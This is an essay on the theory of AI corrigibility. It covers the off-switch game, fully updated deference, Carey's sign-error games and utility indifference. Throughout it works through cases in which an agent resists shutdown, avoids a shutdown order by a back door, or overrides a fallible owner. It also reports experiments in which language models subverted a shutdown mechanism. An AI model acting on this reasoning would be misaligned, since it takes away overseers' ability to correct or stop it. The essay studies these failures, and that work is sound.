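### A person who makes mistakes

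The boxes example gives a simple rule for when an agent should put up with human error. Let p be the probability that the owner wants the space, and suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whichever she wants. Waiting is worth 10 when she wants the space and correctly allows the action, and −10 when she wants the boxes and wrongly allows it:

10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε).

Switching off is worth 0, so waiting beats it when p > ε. Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, so waiting beats it when 10p − 10ε > 20p − 10, or p < 1 − ε. For an error rate below one half, the assistant therefore waits only while p lies between ε and 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1:

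| p | Acting | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting, if she errs 10% of the time | Δ with 10% errors | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Switches off |
| 0.3 | −4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Waits |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Waits |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Waits |
| 0.85 | 7 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | Waits |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 | Acts |

When the stakes are equal, the assistant defers to its owner if it thinks she is more likely to be right than it is. She is right 90 per cent of the time. At p = 0.85, the assistant would be right 85 per cent of the time by acting, so it leaves the choice to her. At p = 0.95, it would be right more often than she is, so it acts without deferring to her.

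The stakes are often unequal. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the agent to have any belief about U, and they let the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. The agent's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. Acting beats waiting when

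Pr(good) × Pr(she errs | good) × gain > Pr(bad) × Pr(she is right | bad) × loss.

The left side is the good she would wrongly prevent, and the right side is the harm she would rightly prevent. Suppose the boxes might contain the only copies of some family letters, so that throwing them out by mistake does 1,000 units of harm instead of 10. She still errs one time in ten. An assistant that is 99.5 per cent sure she wants the space now values acting at about 5 and waiting at about 8.5. It keeps waiting until it is roughly 99.9 per cent sure, whereas with equal stakes it would have acted at 90 per cent. An agent that takes the possibility of disaster seriously can therefore defer to a fallible person even when it is very confident.

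Wängberg and colleagues get their result by treating a human who errs as someone who rationally pursues the opposite of what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues object that real people don't minimise their own utility. That is true, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two choices every mistake means picking the worse one. A more serious limitation is that the five numbers are enough only if her error rate doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she judges it correctly half the time when it is worth 1 and always when it is worth 19. She is right 75 per cent of the time and the average gain is 10, so the formula gives 7.5. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 9.75, so the formula undervalues waiting for someone who makes her mistakes when little is at stake.

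### What raises and lowers the incentive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume just such a person. Their noisily rational human lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. With β near 0 she never errs, and with a very large β she might as well toss a coin. With β = 5 she lets through an action that costs her 1 about 45 per cent of the time, one that costs her 10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one that costs her 30 about one time in 400.

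They also assume that the agent's belief about U is Gaussian, or bell-shaped, with mean μ and variance σ². Their second theorem is that

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Let C be the event that the human corrects the agent, meaning that she overrides what it would have done on its best guess. If μ is positive, the agent would have acted, so she corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, it would have switched off, so she corrects it by letting it go ahead. The agent expects its best guess to be better than the alternative by |μ|. If corrections were random, each would lower the expected reward by |μ|, so accepting them would lower it by |μ| Pr(C) overall.

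On the other side, π′ is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely she is to allow an action if it is worth slightly more to her. Its average, E[π′], measures how closely her decisions follow her interests, and σ² measures how uncertain the agent still is. Their product is the covariance between her decision and U, which is what made waiting worthwhile. The theorem holds for any belief when it is written in terms of the covariance, so one can check it on the boxes. With p = 0.6 and 10 per cent errors, she stops the assistant with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. The expected loss from correction is 2 × 0.42 = 0.84, the covariance is 3.84, and the difference, Δ, is 3, as before.

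If her errors come from bell-shaped noise in her judgement, as in the main model that Benavoli and colleagues use, one can work out the Gaussian formula by hand. Here are three invented cases:

| Agent's belief about U | Δ if she never errs | Δ if her judgement has noise with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 10 | 3.07 | 1.91 |
| Mean 20, standard deviation 10 | 0.08 | −0.54 |
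| Mean 2, standard deviation 2 | 0.17 | −0.69 |

The agent in the top row is unsure whether the action is good, so it waits for the human whether she is perfect or noisy. In the middle row, the action looks so good that a noisy human's veto is unlikely to be right. In the bottom row, the agent expects only a small gain, but it has so little doubt about U that it can't learn much from a noisy human. The agents in the middle and bottom rows wait for a perfect human, though they gain little by waiting, and act without waiting for a noisy one.

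The agent never waits if E[π′] is negative, meaning that on average the human is more likely to press the off switch when the action is better. The agent also gains less from waiting if the human is very predictable, since it already knows what she will do.

### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider some refusals to defer acceptable. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has clear information about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly. It would be irresponsible, they write, for the car to show the child "a big red off switch". Their argument depends on the toddler's limited ability to reason, and they add that it clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

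But the car itself judges whether a passenger is as unreliable as a toddler. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that it is driving well. With equal stakes, it will override anyone it expects to be wrong more than 1 per cent of the time, which includes most adults. If an adult passenger reaches for the switch because she has seen the car misread a road sign, an overconfident car will ignore her as it would ignore the child. The car does the same calculation in both cases, although an outside observer can see that it should ignore only the child.

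Neth concludes that the off-switch game doesn't solve the problem it was designed for. Its appeal was that designers who can't specify the right reward function wouldn't need to, because the agent would defer. But if people sometimes send misleading signals, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, and Neth thinks the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function. This seems correct as a criticism of the guarantee of deference. The agent's prior only has to leave some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad if the human is perfect, but the actual probabilities matter if the human is fallible. This leaves the weaker claim that uncertainty pushes an agent towards deference by an amount that depends on its beliefs and on the person it is dealing with.

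### Why designers can't simply add more uncertainty

More uncertainty gives an agent a stronger incentive to wait, so a designer might make the agent less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a modified version of the game, in which a designer builds a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how preferences vary across customers, and the customer will give the robot a noisy indication of what the action is worth to them. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to believe these indications are noisier than they are.

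The robot's incentive to wait rose with its uncertainty. But the robot produced the most value for the customer when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. As the designer added more uncertainty than that, the value fell, and it fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Part of the loss comes from waiting for a fallible person when the evidence already justifies acting. If the assistant has good evidence that p is 0.95, acting on the boxes is worth 9. If its designer has instead made it believe that p is 0.6, it waits for its owner, who errs one time in ten, and the result is worth only 8.5 to her.

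The rest comes from poor proposals, which an off switch can't make up for. Suppose the assistant can cook one of ten dishes, of which its owner would enjoy only one, and the evidence points to the right one with 80 per cent probability. A dish she enjoys is worth 10, and she can veto a dish but not name another. If the assistant follows the evidence and waits for her approval, the evening is worth 8 on average. If it ignores the evidence and proposes a dish at random, she vetoes nine proposals in ten and the average falls to 1. With only two dishes, the average for a random proposal would be 5. In either case, the excessively uncertain assistant does no harm, but it often leaves its owner without dinner.

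Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also expect that as an agent's decisions become more complex, it will be harder to give the agent an incentive to accept oversight. This is awkward for a safety proposal, because people most want to be able to stop the systems that have the most options.

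### What becomes of the instrumental subgoals

Shah applies the same reasoning to how reward uncertainty affects instrumental subgoals. He first considers an AI system that maximises its current estimate of the reward while people keep correcting that estimate through feedback. This system has the usual incentive to protect its goal, which it can do by turning the feedback off. The assistant that averages first, which values waiting at 1.2 and acting at 2, is a system of this kind. If the system instead plans with the whole distribution over reward functions, it expects feedback to help it do better on the true reward function, so it has an incentive to keep learning instead of protecting its current estimate. It may still protect a faulty way of interpreting people, but Shah treats that as a robustness problem, because the incentive is right as long as the learning works.

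Uncertainty about reward weakens an agent's reason to resist shutdown but does not remove it. Shah argues that an agent that thinks people are rational enough should take an attempt to turn it off as strong evidence that it is making things worse, and so allow it. The agent still has reason to guard against power cuts, thieves and other interference that gives it little evidence about what its owner wants. The off-switch game also assumes that the agent can learn only from the human's decision. Shah and Hadfield-Menell et al. both acknowledge that an agent that could learn in some other way might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

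The off-switch game doesn't model acquiring resources such as money or computing power, but its first theorem applies to decisions about acquiring them. Waiting is strictly better only if the agent thinks the action might be bad. Resources are useful for almost any goal, so acquiring more is good under most of the reward functions an agent considers. Suppose the assistant could take control of its owner's savings, and this would be worth 1 whether she likes tea or coffee. Its uncertainty about which she likes gives it no reason to ask her first. If she never errs, Δ is 0, and if she errs one time in ten, Δ is −0.1 and it takes the money.

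The possibility that she would mind could restrain the assistant. If it also considers a reward function on which losing control of her savings is worth −10 to her, then with the same error rate it asks first once it gives that function a probability of more than about 1 per cent. So the agent still has an incentive to acquire resources unless its designers have made it uncertain about whether people object to losing control.

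## What happens to deference once the agent has learned enough

The household assistant leaves decisions to its owner because she knows what she wants and it doesn't. But its job also requires it to find out what she wants, and the more it finds out, the less it can learn from her decisions. Once an agent has learned all it can about people's preferences, it gains nothing more by letting them decide. Critics of reward uncertainty call this the problem of fully updated deference.

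### Two more clues about the boxes

In the boxes example, with 10 at stake either way, the assistant thought there was a 0.6 probability that its owner wanted the space, and it expected her to err one time in ten. Suppose it now finds, without asking her, that she has measured the hall for a bookcase, and then hears her complain to a friend about the clutter. It treats these clues as independent signals, each right 80 per cent of the time, so each multiplies the odds that she wants the space by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds rise from 1.5 to 6 and then to 24.

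| Clues so far | p | Acting | Waiting, if she errs 10% of the time | Δ with 10% errors | Δ if she never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| One | 0.857 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Two | 0.96 | 9.2 | 8.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

After the second clue, the assistant throws out the boxes without consulting its owner, though she is as reliable as before and nobody has changed its program. If both clues had pointed the other way, p would have fallen to about 0.09 and the assistant would have dropped the plan, also without consulting her. Before it sees either clue, it can calculate a 68 per cent chance that two clues will be enough to make it stop asking.

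The assistant is still uncertain when it stops looking for clues. There is a 22 per cent chance that a third clue would point the other way and the assistant would go back to its owner. That chance makes the third clue worth about 0.1, so if the downside of looking for it is greater than that, the assistant acts on what it has.

Michael Cohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, argues that uncertainty is therefore the wrong thing to look at. Uncertainty makes no difference to an agent that expects to learn nothing more. He thinks that what makes an agent cautious is the amount by which it expects its beliefs to change over the next m steps:

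E[Σ_θ P_{t+m}(θ) log(P_{t+m}(θ) / P_t(θ))].

In the boxes example, the expected information from the next clue is 0.27 bits at the start, 0.14 bits after one favourable clue and 0.05 bits after two. Cohen points out that this quantity goes to zero. Shah objected that the theorem Cohen cited doesn't show how fast, and Cohen replied that he believed the sum over all time was finite. The sum must be finite in the boxes example, because the assistant starts with only 0.97 bits of uncertainty and can't expect to gain more than that. If the boxes are all it is unsure about, its reason to defer is limited and runs out as it learns.

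### The sixth option

So far the assistant has only come across clues about human reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argues that a capable agent would resist shutdown so that it could go looking for them. He makes the argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital.

The article's example is an AI that considers three utility functions, U1, U2 and U3, and assigns each a probability of one third. No single outcome is nearly best for all three. The AI also believes that people know which one is right, in the sense that if Uᵢ is the true function, people left to themselves will pursue values Vᵢ that score fairly well under Uᵢ. The AI begins to act on U1 and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U1 must be wrong and assigns U2 and U3 a probability of one half each.

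The article uses symbols, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose the AI can score 100 on either remaining function by optimising it alone, but would then score 0 on the other. It can also find a compromise that scores 55 on both, and people working without it would score 60 on whichever function is true.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| π1: carry on optimising U1 | 0 |
| π2: switch to U2 | 50 |
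| π3: switch to U3 | 50 |
| π4: optimise the average of U2 and U3 | 55 |
| π5: shut down and leave it to people | 60 |
| π6: avoid shutdown, find out which function is true, then optimise it | 90, if it expects to find the right one nine times in ten |

With only the first five options, the AI shuts down. In general it does so when

½U2(u) + ½U3(u) < ½U2(v2) + ½U3(v3),

where u is the outcome of optimising the average, and v2 and v3 are the outcomes people would reach by pursuing V2 and V3. The AI may think that people are much less capable than it is, as it does here, and still prefer shutdown because people will aim at the right target. It won't if a compromise is good enough. If U2 counts paperclips and U3 counts staples, filling half the universe with each will probably beat anything people would do.

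Once π6 is an option, it beats shutdown in this example whenever the AI expects to identify the right function more than 60 per cent of the time. Making the AI unsure between more functions doesn't make shutdown the better choice. Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, notes that if people might want any of a million things, shutdown beats guessing even when their aims correlate only very slightly with the AI's true target. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley.) With a million candidates, a guess is worth almost nothing and shutdown is still worth 60, but finding out which function is right is still worth 90.

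Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn and then decide, which is π6. They left a multi-step version of the game to future work.

In the boxes example, suppose the assistant has no clues yet, so p = 0.6, and its owner presses the switch. Since she errs one time in ten, p falls to 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. Throwing out the boxes is now worth about −7.1, and switching off is worth 0. But if the assistant ignores the switch and collects the two clues, there is a 13 per cent chance that both will favour throwing the boxes out. That would raise p to 0.73, and the assistant would throw them out. In every other case it would leave them alone. Ignoring the switch is therefore worth 0.57 overall, more than switching off, so the assistant ignores it even though it thinks she is probably right.

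If she never erred, the press would have lowered p to 0 and the assistant would have gained nothing by resisting. Because she can err, it gains a little in this example, but it would give up that gain if it thought her dislike of being ignored was greater than 0.57. In Arbital's example the gain is much larger, because shutdown would lose everything a more capable optimiser could have done for people.

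The article adds that an agent can behave this way before it has learned anything. If people can predict that it will eventually want to run things without interference, a sufficiently advanced agent can predict this too, and will act to protect that future. The article describes such an agent as behaving as though it had already updated, which is slightly too strong. A Bayesian agent can't predict which candidate it will come to favour, because if it could, it would already favour that candidate. It can predict only that it will know enough to manage without people. That gives it a reason to guard its off switch from the start, but no reason to do anything drastic before it has finished learning.

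### When the agent becomes certain

Whether an agent still defers after it has finished learning depends on the person as well as the agent. If the agent is certain about the reward and the human never errs, it is indifferent between waiting and acting, as in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark in a footnote that the agent might still need the human because she may know some fact about the world without which its plan would be disastrous. But it would then be deferring because of her factual knowledge, not because it was uncertain about reward.

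An agent that is certain about a human's reward will override her if she sometimes makes mistakes. Her objections won't restore its deference, because it will attribute every press of the off switch to a mistake.

An agent that is confident but not certain is easier to persuade. Suppose that she presses the switch after the assistant has seen its two clues, when p is 0.96, but before the boxes are gone. Her press divides the odds by 9, lowering p to 0.73, and the assistant carries on. If she presses again and it treats this as a fresh judgement, p falls to 0.23 and it stops. Persistence can therefore work, but only while there is still something to save, and only if the agent believes that her errors are independent. If it thinks that she has one settled misconception, it learns nothing new from the second press.

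### Doubt that no evidence removes

Perhaps an agent would never be fully updated, because the same behaviour can fit more than one reward function. The remaining uncertainty is sometimes harmless. If the agent can't tell whether the right drink is worth 1 or 2 to its owner, it makes the same drink either way, so it has no reason to consult her.

Some uncertainty about what a person wants remains however much the agent observes. Suppose an assistant repeatedly asks its owner whether to clear out some boxes, and nine times in ten she tells it to leave them alone. She may want to keep the boxes and misspeak one time in ten, or she may want them gone and say the opposite of what she wants nine times in ten. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so under Bayes' rule their relative odds stay the same as in the prior, however many answers the assistant hears.

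This remaining doubt gives the assistant no reason to defer. If she uses the switch the way she answers questions, she will press it nine times in ten under either hypothesis, so the assistant learns nothing from a press about which one is true. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting the space, acting has an expected value of 2 and waiting has an expected value of only 0.2.

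The designers could rule out the strange hypothesis by telling the assistant that people rarely say the opposite of what they want. Her press would then be evidence of what she wants again, but so would everything else she says and does, and the assistant could go back to learning without her permission.

Arbital's article generalises this into an argument against trying to preserve deference through uncertainty that the AI can't resolve. The AI will prefer shutdown only if it believes that people will act differently depending on whether U2 or U3 is correct, and in a way that better suits the correct one. In that case, it can learn which is correct by watching them. If people would do much the same in either case, with fairly good results on both functions, the AI could probably do something even better on both. If the uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour, the AI has no reason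 to defer to humans about it and will average over it.

The argument has a gap that the article doesn't discuss. People might discover what they want only by living without the AI. Their behaviour after shutdown would then depend on the true reward function, but the AI couldn't observe that behaviour while it was running. An AI that believed this would have a lasting reason to shut down. It would also be of little use, since it could never learn what people want.

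An agent that averages over the reward functions it can't rule out may still be careful. If an action is worth 10 under one candidate function and −1,000 under another, and the two are equally likely, the action's average value is −495 and the agent won't take it. But the agent decides this without asking anyone, and it will also act without asking when an action's average value is positive.

Changing tastes are a better reason to expect deference to last, because they give the agent something new to learn. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each night that its owner changes her mind about the boxes. By morning it is never more than 99 per cent sure of what she wants. With equal stakes, it therefore keeps waiting indefinitely for an owner who errs less than 1 per cent of the time, but once it has seen enough, it stops waiting for one who errs one time in ten. So deference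 lasts only if the agent expects its owner to change her mind at least as often as it expects her to make a mistake, unless a wrong action would do much more harm than a right one would do good.

Sometimes there is no preference to identify. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who has to choose between options she can't compare. If she faces the same choice more than once, she may pick at random and so reverse herself. They prove that she will look irrational to a robot that assumes she always has a preference.

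A robot that thinks its owner is less rational defers to her less. Suppose the owner errs one time in ten when she can compare the options, but one decision in four is between things she can't compare, and half of those choices look like mistakes. Her apparent error rate is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. The assistant then stops waiting for her at p = 0.8 instead of 0.9, so the first clue about the boxes is enough to make it act without her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must allow for incomplete preferences.

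### If the agent turns out to be right

Shah, in a comment on Cohen's post, says he doesn't find fully updated deference a very compelling problem. He has two other objections to reward uncertainty as a method for making a superintelligent system safe. It seems hard to write down a distribution guaranteed to include the true utility function, and to interpret observations correctly as evidence about that function. If both difficulties vanished, he thinks maximising expected utility would be fine, even though the system would prevent people from shutting it down. He calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible". Alexander calls this kind of AI a "sovereign", meaning one so good that nobody would ever want to stop or redirect it.

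The box example supports Shah's view. If the assistant always waits for its owner, whatever the clues show, the result is worth 5 to her on average. If it checks both clues and then acts, waits or drops the plan, whichever seems best, the average rises to 5.28. She is better off with an assistant that stops deferring when it knows enough, provided it correctly judges how much it knows.

Now suppose the assistant's only mistake is to treat the two clues as independent. She measured the hall and complained about the clutter in the same passing mood, so the second clue always agrees with the first and adds nothing to it. Because the assistant counts both, it acts when they are favourable, gives up when they are unfavourable, and never consults her, although on the evidence it really has, it should consult her in both cases. The result is worth 4 to her, compared with 5 if it had waited. That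 loss is more than three times what she could have gained from a perfectly calibrated assistant.

A defender of assistance games could reply that this is an ordinary mistake. If the agent is right that shutdown would be bad for people, resisting serves them. If it is wrong, such mistakes will become rarer as AI systems become more capable. That is plausible for mistakes of fact, since a better assistant would notice that the two clues go together. But whether a complaint about clutter counts as evidence that she wants the boxes gone, or only that she was tired, depends on how the designers told the assistant to interpret people. Shah describes the probability of an observation given a utility function as "arbitrary and not a fact about the world". A more intelligent agent will apply its rule for interpreting people more thoroughly, but its observations may never show it that the rule is wrong.

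The dispute is therefore partly about the purpose of corrigibility. Someone who expects to get value learning right can do without it, but others want it because they expect to get value learning wrong. They hoped that the agent's uncertainty would let people fix the mistake afterwards. Fully updated deference rules that out in the long run, because the designers still have to supply a procedure that gives the right answer once the agent has all the evidence.

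The agent may take a long time to learn enough. An agent that expects to serve people for a million years loses only a ten-thousandth of that time by studying for a century, so it has good reason to be thorough before it does anything it can't undo. Designers could use an uncertain agent in the meantime and keep improving its model of people. But they would have to make those changes while the agent still accepted them, and by Arbital's argument about foresight, a sufficiently advanced agent may object well before it has finished learning.

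### Russell's answers

Alexander sent his account to Russell and Yudkowsky and published their replies. Russell holds that the agent would let people switch it off. Arbital's sixth option begins with the agent staying on to observe, and Russell applies the off-switch game to this action too. The agent should announce that it means to keep observing and give people the chance to stop it, unless it is already certain what they will decide. He sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it isn't, perhaps because the agent is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the agent has the usual reason to defer.

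This is correct for a person who never errs, but not for the fallible owner who pressed the switch, because the assistant valued staying on to observe at 0.57 and switching off at 0. In Arbital's example, people want to stop the AI because of what it will do after it finishes observing, not because of the observing itself.

Russell also thinks the argument rests on a misunderstanding of his group's proposal. In Alexander's illustration, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. When people try to shut it down, it asks them, learns that they like red, kills them and makes red paperclips. Russell objects that an AI could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given it a prior that gave zero probability to everything except people wanting paperclips in one of three colours. He thinks this just repeats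 the familiar point that an AI with a fixed, known utility function won't want to be switched off.

Yudkowsky replies that the AI can stop exploring before it is certain, once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, as the assistant did at 96 per cent, and that it then maximises the average of the remaining possibilities. He is right about when an agent stops. But he also claims that for any learning rule anybody knows how to state, this average will be so far from human values that maximising it destroys everything people care about. That claim is a judgement about the learning rules and doesn't follow from when the agent stops. Neither he nor Russell offers evidence in the exchange that would settle it.

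Alexander and Russell also disagree about small errors. Alexander holds that the argument applies even if the AI's final utility function is only 0.1 per cent different from the true one. Russell answers that people who get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had are probably far better off than they would be unaided. His answer is hard to dispute because he measures the error by its result, but a small error in the function can have a large result. For example, a cook who knows everything about a guest's tastes except her nut allergy could serve her a meal that makes her seriously ill.

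Russell also complains that critics undersell the progress made by having a machine learn preferences. Alexander had said that this only moves the problem up a level, since someone still has to get the rules for learning right. Russell replies that someone who needs the square root of a trillion-digit number could guess it or could write an algorithm and prove it correct, and that nobody would say the algorithm merely moves the problem up a level. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences, but denies that this helps with shutdown. He argues that nobody would need to stop a machine with a perfect rule, and that a machine whose rule was missing a line would prevent anyone from adding it.

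Alexander declined to judge between Russell and Yudkowsky. He thinks Yudkowsky's position makes sense if the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct, and that Russell's makes sense otherwise. This seems right, and it means that fully updated deference removes the protection people hoped to have if the specification was bad, but is not a separate way for a well-specified agent to fail.

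### An agent that doubts its own conclusions

According to Arbital, designers would like an agent that draws the same conclusion from a shutdown attempt as the people making it. Those people want to switch the machine off because they think its way of learning about values will lead it to the wrong answer, even after it has taken their objection into account. The agent would have to believe this about itself. But an ordinary Bayesian agent that sees people walking towards the button updates on what it has seen and then trusts the updated belief. Nothing in its reasoning leads it to conclude that this belief is still worse than people's own judgement.

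The Arbital article compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses. Either choice is therefore evidence that he should have made the other. Similarly, an agent that people could always correct would need to believe that whatever it concludes about the true utility function will be wrong, including any conclusion that allows for this, and that the only safe choice is to shut down. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but the article leaves open whether any of them would produce a correctable agent.

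Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) still regarded the problem as unsolved in 2025. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that MIRI held workshops for mathematicians on how to build an agent that would let people press a button to switch its utility function, and that nobody came up with a really good idea. This is weak evidence that there is no solution, since, as the supplement acknowledges, the world has put far less effort into this question than into string theory.

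The supplement also says MIRI would have done better to call this a preference-learning problem, because pressing the button gives the agent one more yes-or-no answer about what people want. It lists three ways a preference-learning agent can go wrong. The agent can remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences. It can manipulate people, or its own observations, so that it appears to have easily satisfied preferences. Or it can work out where its learning will end, go straight there, and ignore the "frantically waving humans" who say they made a mistake.

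An assistance-game agent has a response to the first two. It has an incentive to keep learning, and it gains nothing by manipulating its owner's answers because it wants to satisfy the preferences she already has. This assumes that it doesn't believe it can change those preferences. It has no similar response to the third, which is the problem of fully updated deference again.

All of this is theory, and there is little evidence from working systems. Benavoli and colleagues cite a study by Schlatter and others in which several large language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The cause is in dispute. One reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* said an investigation by the researcher Neel Nanda had found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do. A researcher at Palisade, the group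 that ran the experiments, replied that confusion doesn't explain why some models kept resisting after being told explicitly what took priority.

Neither explanation has much to do with fully updated deference. To test for that problem, an experimenter would have to give an agent more and more evidence about what a person wants and see whether the agent becomes less willing to let that person stop it.

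## When the agent's model of human reward is wrong

The off-switch theorems show that waiting is best by the agent's own estimate. It is also best for the human only if the designers have correctly specified the reward functions the agent considers, their prior probabilities, and the rule by which the agent treats her behaviour as evidence about her reward. An agent has no reason to wait if the action isn't bad under any reward function it considers. Observing her behaviour can't change this, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between possibilities the agent already considers. Statisticians call the agent's model misspecified if it excludes the truth about what she wants or about how her behaviour reflects it.

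### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a series of abstract games around a single programming mistake, which the boxes in the hall can illustrate. In this version, the assistant can throw out the boxes or sweep around them. Sweeping is worth 1. Throwing them out is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 if the boxes hold rubbish and 1 if they hold things the owner treasures, so it is worth either 2 or −50. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the owner knows which is right. She orders one action or the other, and the assistant decides whether to obey. It assumes that she gives the best order at least 99 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random.

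With probability 0.1, and independently of θ, the programmers have typed a plus for the minus, so that the assistant values throwing out the boxes at 2 + 52θ. It doesn't know that its formula may be wrong. By the faulty formula, throwing them out is worth 2 or 54, and both are more than 1, so it throws them out whatever she orders. The best she can do is to give honest orders:

| Assistant's formula | θ | Probability | What the assistant does | True reward |
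|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.45 | Throws out the boxes | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.45 | Sweeps | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 0.05 | Throws out the boxes | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 0.05 | Throws out the boxes | −50 |

The last row contributes −2.5 to the average. The other rows contribute 1.45, so the total is −1.05, and she would be better off with no assistant.

Suppose the human also has an off switch, so she can order the assistant to shut down after it has picked up the boxes. Shutting down is worth 0. The correct assistant would obey. The faulty one believes that carrying on is worth at least 2, so by its formula shutting down is never the right order, and it must attribute the order to one of her rare slips. Since a slip is equally likely whatever the boxes hold, the assistant learns nothing from the order and carries on, and the average is still −1.05.

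Carey explains that the off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it relies on the agent having the correct posterior (its belief after seeing the evidence). In this case the posterior is wrong, and more evidence won't correct it. He adds that a wrong prior could cause the same problem, and a bad discount rate could cause a related one.

He chose the numbers to make the game a losing one. If destroying her treasures cost 20 instead of 50, the average would be 0.45 and the assistant would be worth having. But the faulty assistant would still ignore the order to shut down, for a reason unrelated to how likely the error was.

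### Hard-wiring the switch

The designers could take the decision away from the assistant by programming it to shut down whenever she gives the order, and leaving everything else to its own judgement. She can then always order it to sweep. A correct assistant sweeps, for a reward of 1. A faulty one picks up the boxes, which shows her that something is wrong, and she shuts it down for a reward of 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. (She can raise this to 1.45 by ordering the boxes out whenever they hold rubbish.)

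Hard-wired obedience works until the assistant finds a back door through which it can carry the boxes without passing her. A faulty assistant believes that she would shut it down only by mistake, but it will avoid even a small chance of a mistake if the detour has no downside. It therefore takes the back door, which brings back the loss of 50 and makes the game a losing one again. Hard-wiring makes the assistant obey the order if it hears it, but doesn't stop it from avoiding hearing the order.

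Carey tries two ways of adjusting the reward so that the assistant won't avoid the human. One is to give it a large reward for shutting down. That removes the faulty assistant's reason to use the back door, but the correct assistant gets the same reward, so it shuts down too instead of doing its job. With both shut down, the average is 0.

The other is utility indifference, an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An assistant that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from continuing, so it should neither seek shutdown nor avoid it. In the simplest version, the designers calculate this reward at the moment when she can give the order. The assistant is then indifferent to shutdown once it is in front of her, but it still has to choose a door. It goes past her, where she can stop it, if the route through the back door is slightly longer, but it takes the back door if that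 route is slightly shorter. Carey thinks a small benefit from avoiding the button is as realistic as a small disadvantage, since an agent might find another use for the button's parts or computing power.

Designers could try to keep the assistant exactly indifferent at every moment, including when it chooses a door. Its preferences would then often not determine what it does. If the designers told it to break ties by obeying her, it would obey whenever its action could affect the chance of a shutdown. Carey points out that this defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

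### How much obedience to give up

CIRL's inventors had studied wrong models of human reward themselves. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a repeated game. In each round, a human orders an action, and a robot hears the order and decides what to do. The robot assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, R = θ · φ(a), where φ(a) lists the features of action a and θ holds the weights the human gives them. For a drink, the features might be heat, strength and sweetness.

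If the robot's model is right, it loses some reward by always obeying a person who sometimes errs. Suppose she gives the best order nine times in ten. A robot that always obeys her does the right thing nine times in ten, while one that learns her reward weights from her orders eventually does the right thing every time, because it ignores the bad order. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if she never errs. The more she errs, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, though it also learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence.

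A wrong model can make the robot disobey good orders. A robot of this kind provably never follows an order that no weighting of its features could make the best one. For example, suppose an assistant can set the heating to low, medium or high, and its model of the user's reward has one feature, warmth, with the values −1, 0 and 1. High is best if the user likes warmth and low is best if she dislikes it, so no weight makes medium the single best setting. However often she orders medium, the assistant's best explanation is that she hardly cares about the temperature and is choosing more or less at random. Slight evidence in either direction is then enough to make it choose low or high. A second feature, such as distance from a comfortable temperature, would let it learn that she prefers medium.

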